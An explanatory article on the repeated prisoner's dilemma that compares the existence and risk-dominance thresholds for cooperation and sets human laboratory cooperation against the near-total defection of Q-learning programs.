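# When a cooperative equilibrium exists but learning agents rarely reach it

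## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and when cooperation is an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get a higher payoff if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play only once, game theory predicts that both will defect. If they expect to play again, each can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round, and that prospect may be enough to keep both cooperating.

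In one version of the game, two cooperators earn 40 points each, two defectors earn 25 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 50 and leaves the cooperator with 12. After every round there is a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, because there are cooperative strategies that neither player gains by abandoning. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) reported that New York University students who played this game for money cooperated in 58.7% of rounds. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to pairs of programs that learn by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Once trained, the programs cooperated in 0.35% of rounds. The cooperative equilibrium existed for both groups, so its existence cannot explain why the students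 cooperated far more often than the programs.

### A single round

Economists write the four payoffs as T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (here 50), R the reward when both cooperate (40), P the punishment when both defect (25), and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (12). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many authors add the condition 2R > T + S. As Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) explain in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, this ensures that two players can't do better than cooperating by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 31 points a round, while steady cooperation earns 40. In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette kept T, P and S fixed and set R at 32, 40 or 48. Kasberger and colleagues adopted the same payoffs, so the human and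 program results are directly comparable.

In a single round, a player facing a cooperator earns 50 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever a player believes the other will do, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), mutual defection remains the only pair of strategies in the one-shot game that are best responses to each other when players experiment at random, whatever the rate of exploration.

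Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium either. In the last round there is no later play to influence, so both players defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the second-to-last round can't change what happens in the last, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

### Repetition and the strategies it allows

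Laboratories create such a game by ending it at random, a method Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that all the players know. This probability is the discount factor, δ. In theoretical work, δ is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. The two are equivalent for players who care only about their expected points. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and a player in any given round can expect three more. (The games in Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions averaged 4.42 rounds at this δ.) For a learning program, δ is just a number in its learning formula.

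A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after any history of play. There are infinitely many strategies, but most discussion is about a few simple ones. These can all be written in "memory-one" form, where a player's move depends only on what both players did in the last round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | I cooperated, other defected | I defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
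|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Win-shift, lose-shift | defect | defect | defect | cooperate |

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all start by cooperating. Grim trigger keeps cooperating until either player defects, then defects from then on. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift, which some papers call Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move last round, so two players using it return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Two players using win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, cooperating in half of the rounds. Kasberger and colleagues found this rule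 among their trained programs and describe it as previously undocumented.

### The existence threshold

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round. A player who defects earns T once, and after that the best available payoff is P, since the other player will never cooperate again. Defecting therefore brings a one-time gain of T − R and costs R − P in every later round. Later rounds count for δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

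T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1−δ),

and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the existence threshold. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available, because a player can always secure P by defecting. So if grim trigger cannot deter defection, no other threat can sustain steady mutual cooperation.

With T = 50 and P = 25, the threshold is 18/25, or 0.72, at R = 32; 10/25, or 0.40, at R = 40; and 2/25, or 0.08, at R = 48. At δ = 0.75, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for all three rewards, but by very different margins. At R = 40, a defector gains 10 points now and loses an expected 45 later, while at R = 32 the gain is 18 and the expected loss is 21. In a shorter game with δ = 0.5, the expected loss at R = 32 falls to 7, which is less than the gain, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium at that reward.

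In a cooperative equilibrium, carrying out the punishment after a defection must also be each player's best choice. Grim trigger meets this requirement if a defection by either player sets off the punishment, as in the table above. Once both players are going to defect forever, cooperating in any round earns 12 instead of 25 and changes nothing afterwards. The lecture handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that a version in which each player reacts only to the *other* player's defections does not meet the requirement, because a player who has just defected would go on to cooperate with a partner who is about to punish.

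Tit-for-tat, the best-known cooperative strategy, fails for a related reason. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting indefinitely. With the payoffs above and δ = 0.75, a player whose turn it is to retaliate can expect about 135 points from continuing this cycle and 160 from returning to mutual cooperation, so she does better by departing from tit-for-tat. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies and found that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium only if T + S = R + P, and then only at a single value of δ. That equality does not hold for any of the three rewards.

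Three strategies passed their check over a range of δ: always-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so it needs more patient players than grim trigger does. It requires δ > (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.67 at R = 40. At R = 32 the threshold is above 1, so win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium for any δ.

### Why existence settles so little

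Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repeated games have a great many equilibria when players are patient. This result is called the folk theorem because it circulated for years before anyone published it. The classical statement, given in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), covers every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the others can hold her to. Each such combination is the outcome of some equilibrium if the players discount the future little enough. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is P, or 25 points, so any feasible combination that gives each player an average above 25 can be an equilibrium outcome.

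James Friedman's version of the proof uses the same threat as grim trigger. The players follow an agreed pattern of moves, and if anyone departs from it, all of them defect forever. The pattern need not be mutual cooperation, or even fair. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other defects every third round. The first averages about 31 points and the second about 43. Both averages exceed the 25 from mutual defection, so sufficiently patient players could sustain this unequal pattern as an equilibrium too.

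It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, whatever the value of δ. Against an opponent who will defect in every round regardless, a player loses 13 points each time it cooperates and gains nothing later. Raising δ from 0.75 to 0.99 makes cooperation easier to sustain once it is under way, but gives two permanent defectors no reason to change. Above the existence threshold there are always at least two equilibria, one cooperative and one not, and usually many others.

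The economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Working out which one players will reach is known as the problem of equilibrium selection. The existence threshold rules out cooperation when δ is too low, but above the threshold it does not determine whether players will cooperate. The threshold also does not depend on S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects. That omission is one motive for measures such as risk dominance, which assess how attractive cooperation is to a player unsure of the other's strategy.

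### How a Q-learning agent learns

Unlike people in a laboratory, who can reason about what their partner is likely to do, a basic Q-learning agent has no model of its partner. Christopher Watkins devised the method in 1989 for a single agent learning to act in an unfamiliar environment. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that it works under certain conditions.

The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation, or "state", and a column for each action. Each entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and acting as well as it can afterwards. For a memory-one agent in the prisoner's dilemma, the state is what the two players did last round, so the table has four rows, two columns and eight entries. The agent's current strategy is to choose the action with the higher entry in each row. There are sixteen possible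 strategies, and therefore 256 possible pairs when two agents play. An agent without memory has only one row, so it cannot make its move depend on what its partner did and cannot retaliate.

In each round the agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. Without this exploration, an agent with a low estimate for cooperation might never try it again. In many studies, including that of Kasberger and colleagues, ε shrinks towards zero during training. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, instead hold it constant, on the grounds that programs in changing markets probably need to keep exploring.

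After each round the agent corrects one entry of its table, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The term in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to the payoff just received plus the discounted value of the agent's current state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

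Suppose two agents have settled into always defecting at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Each values defection at 25/(1 − 0.75) = 100. Each values cooperation at 12 + 0.75 × 100 = 87, since a lone cooperator gets 12 and then goes back to defecting. If both happen to explore in the same round and cooperate, each gets 40, and its new estimate of the value of cooperating is 40 + 75 = 115. With α = 0.15, the baseline in Kasberger and colleagues, the stored value of cooperating after mutual defection rises from 87 to 91.2. That is still below 100, so the agent goes back to defecting. The value of cooperating would exceed that of defecting only after four such coincidences, with no failed attempt at cooperation in between and nothing else in the table changing.

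Usui and Ueda derived formulas for the entries at each of the three equilibria. For the same payoffs and δ, and with no exploration, the formulas give the following values.

| Both agents play | Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | anything | 87 | 100 |
| Grim trigger | both cooperated | 160 | 125 |
| Grim trigger | anything else | 87 | 100 |
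| Win-stay, lose-shift | both made the same move | 160 | 158.75 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | the moves differed | 120.75 | 145 |

All three are equilibria, but they are not equally secure. A cooperating agent would lose 35 points by defecting under grim trigger but only 1.25 under win-stay, lose-shift, where a small error in the estimates could easily make defecting appear better.

### Two learners at once

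Watkins and Dayan's proof covers an agent in a fixed environment, where the chances of moving from one state to another and the average payoff depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. The agent's value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if it tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate declines suitably. A partner who never changes strategy is a fixed environment in this sense, so a Q-learner can find the best reply to that partner.

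A partner who is also learning does not keep the same strategy. Suppose an agent has correctly learned, against a grim-trigger partner, that cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 160. If exploration and a few unlucky rounds lead the partner to switch to always-defect, the same move is worth 87, and the 160 in the agent's table is out of date. As the agent corrects this entry, its own behaviour changes, which makes some of the partner's entries wrong. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it is worse than ordinary noise because the disturbance comes from another learning process with its own structure, and averaging over many rounds does not remove it.

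Usui and Ueda avoided the difficulty by having the two players take turns, each learning a best reply while the other's strategy stayed fixed. This is a good way to find the points where learning could stop, but it doesn't show whether two agents learning simultaneously will reach any of them. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) conclude that knowing a pair of learners converges is not enough, because the stopping points differ so much in how much cooperation they involve, and the one the pair reaches depends on the dynamics of the learning algorithm.

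## Two measures of how risky cooperation is

A player entering a repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't know which strategy the other player will use. The existence threshold doesn't account for this doubt, known as strategic uncertainty, because it only shows that cooperating is worthwhile against a partner who is certain to use grim trigger. Two related measures do account for it. The size of the belief basin of always-defect, p*, is the lowest probability of meeting a grim-trigger player that makes cooperation worth trying. Risk dominance is a yes-or-no test of whether cooperation is worth trying when that probability is one half.

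In a 2001 working paper, *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski used this kind of reasoning to argue that, for a significant part of the range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is implausible even though it is an equilibrium.

### The repeated game as a stag hunt

Both measures greatly simplify the game by assuming that each player chooses between only two strategies, grim trigger and always-defect, and keeps to that choice throughout. Each of the four possible pairs of strategies then gives the first player an expected total payoff, with later rounds weighted by δ.

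| First player's strategy | Other plays grim trigger | Other plays always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | R/(1−δ) | S + δP/(1−δ) |
| Always-defect | T + δP/(1−δ) | P/(1−δ) |

Two grim-trigger players cooperate in every round, and two permanent defectors never cooperate. If a grim-trigger player meets a permanent defector, the defector gets T and the grim-trigger player gets S in the first round, and both get P in every later round.

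With the payoffs from the previous section (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12), R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the top row is 160 and 87 and the bottom row is 125 and 100. A player does best by matching the other player's strategy, since grim trigger yields 160 rather than 125 against grim trigger, and always-defect yields 100 rather than 87 against always-defect. Both players using grim trigger is therefore one equilibrium, and both using always-defect is another, which is safer but gives each of them less. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

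The reduced game is a stag hunt only above the existence threshold. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, two grim-trigger players earn 64 each, but a player who defects against grim trigger earns 75. Always-defect is then the better choice against either strategy, and the reduced game is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Raising δ to 0.75 changes these payoffs to 128 and 125, which narrowly makes the game a stag hunt.

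Laboratory participants see the payoffs for a single round, not this table. They have to work out the strategies and the totals for themselves, as Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*.

### Deriving p*

Suppose a player believes that the other will use grim trigger with probability p and always-defect with probability 1 − p. Choosing grim trigger has an advantage if the other player turns out to be a cooperator. The advantage is the difference between the two entries in the first column:

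R/(1−δ) − T − δP/(1−δ) = (R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P).

Against a defector, a player who chooses grim trigger earns P − S less than one who defects, which is the difference between the entries in the second column. The loss comes entirely from cooperating in the first round, because both players defect in every later round either way.

Grim trigger is at least as good as always-defect when the expected advantage covers the expected cost:

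p × [(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P)] ≥ (1−p) × (P−S).

Collecting the terms in p gives p × [(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P) + (P−S)] ≥ P − S. The belief at which the two sides are equal is

p* = (P−S) / [(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P) + (P−S)].

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the advantage is 35 points and the loss is 13, so p* = 13/48, or 0.27. A player should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 27% chance that her partner is playing grim trigger. At R = 32, the loss is still 13 but the advantage is only 3, so p* = 13/16, or 0.81. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but in the second a player needs to be more than 80% sure that her partner is playing grim trigger before it makes sense to cooperate.

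The table gives p* for three rewards and four discount factors.

| Reward | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| R = 40 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| R = 48 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The first entry is p* = 1 by convention. The formula gives 6.5, which cannot be a probability. Boczoń and colleagues, among others, use 1 instead because cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game.

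Longer games reduce p* because a failed attempt at cooperation always loses 13 points, while the gain from a successful one grows with the length of the game. At R = 40 and δ = 0.99, a 1% chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is enough to justify cooperating, even though always-defect is still an equilibrium. In his 1991 textbook, Roger Myerson similarly compared tit-for-tat with always-defect and showed that the range of beliefs favouring always-defect vanishes as players become arbitrarily patient.

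Many experimental papers write p* in terms of g = (T−R)/(R−P), the relative gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ = (P−S)/(R−P), the relative loss from cooperating with a defector. In their 2016 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette call p* SizeBAD and write it as (1−δ)ℓ / [1 − (1−δ)(1+g−ℓ)]. With R = 40, g is 0.67 and ℓ is 0.87, and at δ = 0.75 the formula again gives 0.27.

### Risk dominance and the sucker payoff

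Grim trigger risk-dominates always-defect if it is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either, that is, if p* is below one half. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player facing such an opponent expects 123.5 points from grim trigger and 112.5 from always-defect. At R = 32 and the same δ, she expects 107.5 from grim trigger and still 112.5 from always-defect, so always-defect is risk-dominant.

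To find the discount factor at which p* is exactly one half, set the advantage from the derivation equal to the cost:

(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−P) = P − S.

Moving T − P to the right gives (R−P)/(1−δ) = T − S, and solving for δ gives the risk-dominance threshold,

δ = (T+P−R−S)/(T−S).

| Reward | Existence threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| R = 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| R = 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
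| R = 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Of the twelve games in the table of p* values, eleven have a cooperative equilibrium, and in nine of those cooperation is also risk-dominant. The two where it is not risk-dominant are R = 32 with δ = 0.75 and R = 40 with δ = 0.5.

Unlike the existence threshold, the risk-dominance threshold depends on the sucker payoff S. The previous section compared the one-time gain from defecting, T − R, with the later loss, (R−P) × δ/(1−δ). Rearranged in the same way, the condition for risk dominance is

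(T−R) + (P−S) ≤ (R−P) × δ/(1−δ).

This condition adds the loss from being exploited once to the left-hand side of the existence condition. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the left-hand side rises from 10 to 23, still well below the expected later loss of 45. At R = 32 and the same δ, it rises from 18 to 31, above the expected later loss of 21, so the condition fails.

Lowering S therefore makes cooperation riskier without affecting whether it is an equilibrium. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, lowering S from 12 to 0 would raise p* from 0.27 to 0.42, and grim trigger would no longer be risk-dominant if S fell below −10. The existence threshold would remain 0.40 in both cases.

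Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, showed that both thresholds are special cases of one formula. It gives the lowest discount factor at which a player who expects to meet a cooperator with probability p should choose grim trigger. Setting p = 1 gives the existence threshold, and p = 0.5 gives the risk-dominance threshold. For R = 40, the required discount factor is 0.40 at p = 1, 0.43 at p = 0.9, 0.61 at p = 0.5 and 0.77 at p = 0.25. S affects the required discount factor whenever p is below 1.

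The game that both the students and the Q-learning programs played (R = 40, δ = 0.75) comfortably passes the risk-dominance test. The students cooperated in most rounds, but the programs almost never did. So for these programs, at least, risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation any more than the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does.

### Why even odds?

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their argument for treating one half as the dividing line assumes that a player has no idea what her partner believes about her, so she treats every belief from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The partner will play grim trigger if his belief is above p*, so she puts the chance of that at 1 − p*. She needs that chance to be at least p*, which is true when p* is no more than one half. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the chance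 is 0.73 and she needs 0.27. At R = 32, the chance is 0.19 and she needs 0.81.

Harsanyi and Selten did not, however, think risk dominance should decide a game like this. They gave priority to another criterion they defined, payoff dominance, whenever the two conflicted. Payoff dominance favours an equilibrium that pays every player more than another does. *Prisoners’ other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015), the published version of the 2001 working paper, illustrates the conflict with a well-known textbook game. Two players earn 9 each if both choose the first option and 7 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first option gets 0 and the other gets 8. Payoff dominance favours the first option. But a player who switches while the other does not loses only 1 from the first equilibrium and 7 from the second, so the second is risk-dominant.

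Mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff than mutual defection, so the 1988 priority rule implies that players will cooperate whenever a cooperative equilibrium exists, whatever the value of S. Harsanyi reversed this ranking in a 1995 paper and put risk dominance first. Economists who apply risk dominance to repeated games in effect use the 1988 definition without the 1988 ranking, so they need a justification from outside the 1988 theory.

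The even-odds calculation is exact for the reduced two-by-two game but only an analogy for the full repeated game. For games with more than two strategies, Harsanyi and Selten's full definition uses a "tracing procedure", which adjusts the players' initial beliefs along a continuous path until they reach an equilibrium. They defined this procedure only for finite games. Blonski and Spagnolo explain that it does not carry over directly to the infinitely repeated game, because equilibria there are not isolated from each other and the path may not exist. They describe their own measure as only heuristically related to Harsanyi and Selten's.

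### The axiomatic argument

Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2011), took a different route. They wrote down properties that a rule for predicting cooperation ought to have and asked which rule has all of them. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, restates their five axioms, which in plain terms are:

- Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, makes no difference.
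- For any set of payoffs there is a cutoff in δ, and players are likely to cooperate above it.
- The cutoff approaches 1 as S falls without limit. It approaches the existence threshold as S rises to P, where cooperating with a defector costs nothing.
- The long-run gain from cooperation (R − P), the temptation to defect (T − R) and the loss from being exploited (P − S) contribute separately to the prediction, as terms in a sum.
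- The temptation and the loss from being exploited have equal weight.

Only the cutoff (T+P−R−S)/(T−S) satisfies all five axioms. It equals the risk-dominance threshold, which is striking because none of the axioms involves grim trigger or a belief of one half.

The first three axioms are hard to object to. The fifth, equal weighting, is much more demanding, and the result depends heavily on it. In the inequality used to derive p*, the temptation T − R has weight p and the loss P − S has weight 1 − p. These weights are equal only at p = 0.5, so equal weighting is close to assuming even odds. Someone who expects most partners to cooperate (or most to defect) has no obvious reason to accept it. Breitmoser notes that the existence threshold satisfies the fourth axiom but not the fifth.

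Breitmoser also found a different interpretation of the threshold, based on a strategy he calls Semi-Grim. A player using it is most likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation, less likely after exactly one player defected (whoever it was), and least likely after mutual defection. The probabilities leave the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, this requires the probability of cooperating to be 35 percentage points lower after one player defects than after mutual cooperation, and another 46 points lower after mutual defection. A player could cooperate 95%, 60% and 14% of the time, for example. At R = 32 the two drops would be 63 and 46 points, which is impossible because they add up to more than 100. The drops add up to 100 points or less exactly when δ is at or above the risk-dominance threshold.

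On this account, the threshold is where a particular kind of cooperative equilibrium becomes possible, and no player has to consider two possibilities equally likely. A revised version, *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013), emphasised that the equilibrium is robust to small disturbances in the players' utilities and to imperfect monitoring of each other's moves. So even if cooperation does change at the threshold, that would not by itself show that players are reasoning about grim trigger and always-defect.

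### Rare mistakes in a large population

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) gave a third argument that requires neither axioms nor careful reasoning about partners. They studied a finite population in which strategies that are currently doing well spread, others shrink, and players occasionally switch strategy at random. They proved that in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the long-run outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium as these random switches become rare.

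*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) analyses players who see only some of what others did in the past, choose a best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very unlikely, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all of the time. Young called such an equilibrium stochastically stable and proved a general theorem for finding it.

Risk dominance matters here because it determines which equilibrium takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave. Suppose 100 players choose between grim trigger and always-defect by looking at what the others are doing, with R = 40 and δ = 0.75. If everyone is defecting, about 27 players must switch to grim trigger by mistake at the same time before cooperation becomes the better choice for the rest, whereas it takes about 73 simultaneous mistakes to bring a population using grim trigger back to defection. When mistakes are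 rare, 73 at once are vastly less likely than 27, so the population spends nearly all of its time cooperating. At R = 32, where p* is 0.81, defection takes more mistakes to leave than cooperation does, so the population mostly defects.

In this example, p* is also the boundary between populations that drift towards cooperation and those that drift towards defection. The belief basin and the learning basin coincide here, but they may differ for other learning processes.

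*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes two limits of this argument. Glenn Ellison pointed out that the wait for the selected equilibrium can be extremely long. With 100 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, 28 or more would err together less than once in 10³¹ rounds, so any population that could be observed would stay where it started. James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that the result depends on how mistakes happen. If mistakes are more common in some situations than in others, suitable error rates can select either equilibrium.

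The restriction to two strategies also matters, because rare mistakes support the risk-dominance criterion in the two-by-two game but can lead to permanent defection when players have a richer set of strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette, reviewing the theory in 2011, cite a result by Oscar Volij (2002) in which players choose among finite automata, simple machines that carry out repeated-game strategies. Always-defect is the only stochastically stable strategy in that model.

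### Other strategies

Considering only grim trigger and always-defect is partly a matter of convenience. Strategies that behave identically as long as nobody defects, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, can't be ranked against each other by risk. But Boczoń and colleagues give three more substantial reasons for choosing grim trigger to represent cooperation: it can support full cooperation, no other strategy can do so at a lower discount factor, and if the other player turns out to be a defector, the mismatch lasts only one round.

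The last point makes grim trigger the least risky way to cooperate. Blonski and Spagnolo proved that if any cooperative strategy risk-dominates always-defect in a pairwise comparison, grim trigger does too. So if grim trigger fails the two-strategy test, every other cooperative strategy would also fail it.

Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat changes nothing. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat also cooperates once and defects from then on. Against another tit-for-tat player it cooperates throughout, and a permanent defector who meets it gets T once and P afterwards. All four totals are the same, and so is p*. (Tit-for-tat is usually not an equilibrium strategy, for the reasons given in the previous section, but that concerns what happens after a mistake and does not enter these totals.)

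By contrast, a player using win-stay, lose-shift against a permanent defector cooperates in every second round and is exploited each time. The table below shows the totals for the player named in the first column, with R = 40 and δ = 0.75.

| | Against grim trigger | Against win-stay, lose-shift | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 160 | 160 | 87 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 160 | 160 | 70.3 |
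| Always-defect | 125 | 157.1 | 100 |

A player choosing between always-defect and win-stay, lose-shift would need to be 91% sure of meeting a cooperator, compared with 27% when the cooperative strategy is grim trigger. At R = 48, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift drops to 46%, so even this forgiving strategy is risk-dominant. This fits Blonski and Spagnolo's theory, which predicts that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

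Adding win-stay, lose-shift as a third possibility also changes the calculation for a player who intends to use grim trigger. Defecting on a win-stay, lose-shift player earns 157.1, nearly as much as cooperating, so the prospect of meeting one is a much weaker reason to cooperate. The required probability of meeting a cooperator would be 0.82 if every cooperative partner used win-stay, lose-shift, and 0.41 if half used it and half used grim trigger. Partners who cooperate unconditionally would raise this probability even more, since a permanent defector earns 200 from them and a grim-trigger player earns 160.

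So p* is insensitive to some changes in the list of strategies and very sensitive to others, depending on how the changes affect cooperative partners' response to defection. The standard value assumes that these partners all stop cooperating immediately and permanently. A memory-one Q-learning program isn't committed to that response and can end up with any of sixteen rules. For a pair of these programs, 0.27 therefore describes the payoffs, but it is not necessarily the belief, or the mixture of strategies, at which behaviour will tip between cooperation and defection.

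### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Risk dominance puts two games with R = 48 in the same category, although p* is 0.38 in the one with δ = 0.5 and 0.03 in the one with δ = 0.95. A player who thinks there is a 20% chance of meeting a cooperator should defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. Using the value of p* itself preserves this difference. Boczoń and colleagues also use p* to extend the analysis to groups of more than two players.

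Some researchers have instead measured how far δ lies above a threshold, but this distance can rank games differently from p*. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare R = 48 at δ = 0.5 with R = 40 at δ = 0.75. In the first game, δ is further above the existence threshold (0.42 against 0.35), so cooperation should be easier there by this measure. But the first game's p* is higher (0.38 against 0.27), because a shorter game gives a player less to gain from finding a cooperative partner.

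Measuring from the risk-dominance threshold takes S into account but has a similar problem. R = 32 at δ = 0.95 is 0.13 above that threshold, and R = 40 at δ = 0.75 is 0.14 above it. By this measure the second game is slightly more favourable to cooperation, yet p* is 0.10 in the first and 0.27 in the second. As Dal Bó and Fréchette explain in the survey, the boundary between games where cooperation is risk-dominant and those where it isn't is curved, so the ranking depends on whether one measures the distance in δ or in the payoffs. p* avoids this choice, but it doesn't distinguish between games below the existence threshold, where it equals 1 however narrowly cooperation fails to be an equilibrium.

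## How well the measures predict human cooperation

Six of the games in the table of p* values come from the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, which paired each of the three rewards with δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. The experiment had 266 participants in 18 sessions of 12 to 20 people, with three sessions for each game. Everyone in a session played the same repeated game many times, with a new partner drawn at random each time. A session ended with the first repeated game to finish after 50 minutes. By then each person had played between 23 and 77 repeated games, enough to show how behaviour changes with experience.

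The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round of a repeated game. First rounds are easier to compare than later ones because players in later rounds are reacting to what their partners did.

| Game | p* | First repeated game | All repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
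| R = 48, δ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| R = 40, δ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In the first repeated game, p* predicted cooperation poorly. At R = 40, people cooperated less in the longer game than in the shorter one, although cooperation is much less risky in the longer game. Over the whole session, cooperation rose as p* fell, with one exception near the top of the table.

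Dal Bó and Fréchette compared repeated games that began in the first ten rounds of a session with those that began in rounds 111 to 120. In the one game without a cooperative equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% to 5.5%, about the level found in one-shot games. In the two games where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people still mostly learned to defect. First-round cooperation in these games fell from 31% to 14%, then rose to 22%. In five of the six sessions, it was lower in the last repeated game than in the first.

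Where cooperation was risk-dominant, it rose on average from 47% to 71%, but it still ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. At R = 48 and δ = 0.5, where it was risk-dominant, 57% of people cooperated at the start of their first repeated game, but only 39% did so over the whole session. Only the game with the lowest p* reached high cooperation in all three of its sessions.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also ran a regression on whether people cooperated at the start of their last repeated game. A higher p* was associated with less cooperation. This result held after adding indicators for whether cooperation was an equilibrium and whether it was risk-dominant, and neither indicator was statistically significant.

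### Fifteen studies pooled

Six games from one university are limited evidence about people in general. For their 2018 survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, which covered 32 combinations of payoffs and δ and included 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. Nearly three-quarters of these people came from studies that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had worked on, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

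| First-round cooperation | 1st repeated game | 7th | 15th |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperative equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperative equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The two comparisons overlap, since every game where cooperation is risk-dominant also has a cooperative equilibrium. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, separated the groups in a larger collection of 161 sessions that excluded one-shot games. Over all rounds, people cooperated 10.5% of the time when there was no cooperative equilibrium, 18.6% when there was one but cooperation was not risk-dominant, and 53.6% when cooperation was risk-dominant. Cooperation rates therefore differed much more across the risk-dominance threshold than across the existence threshold.

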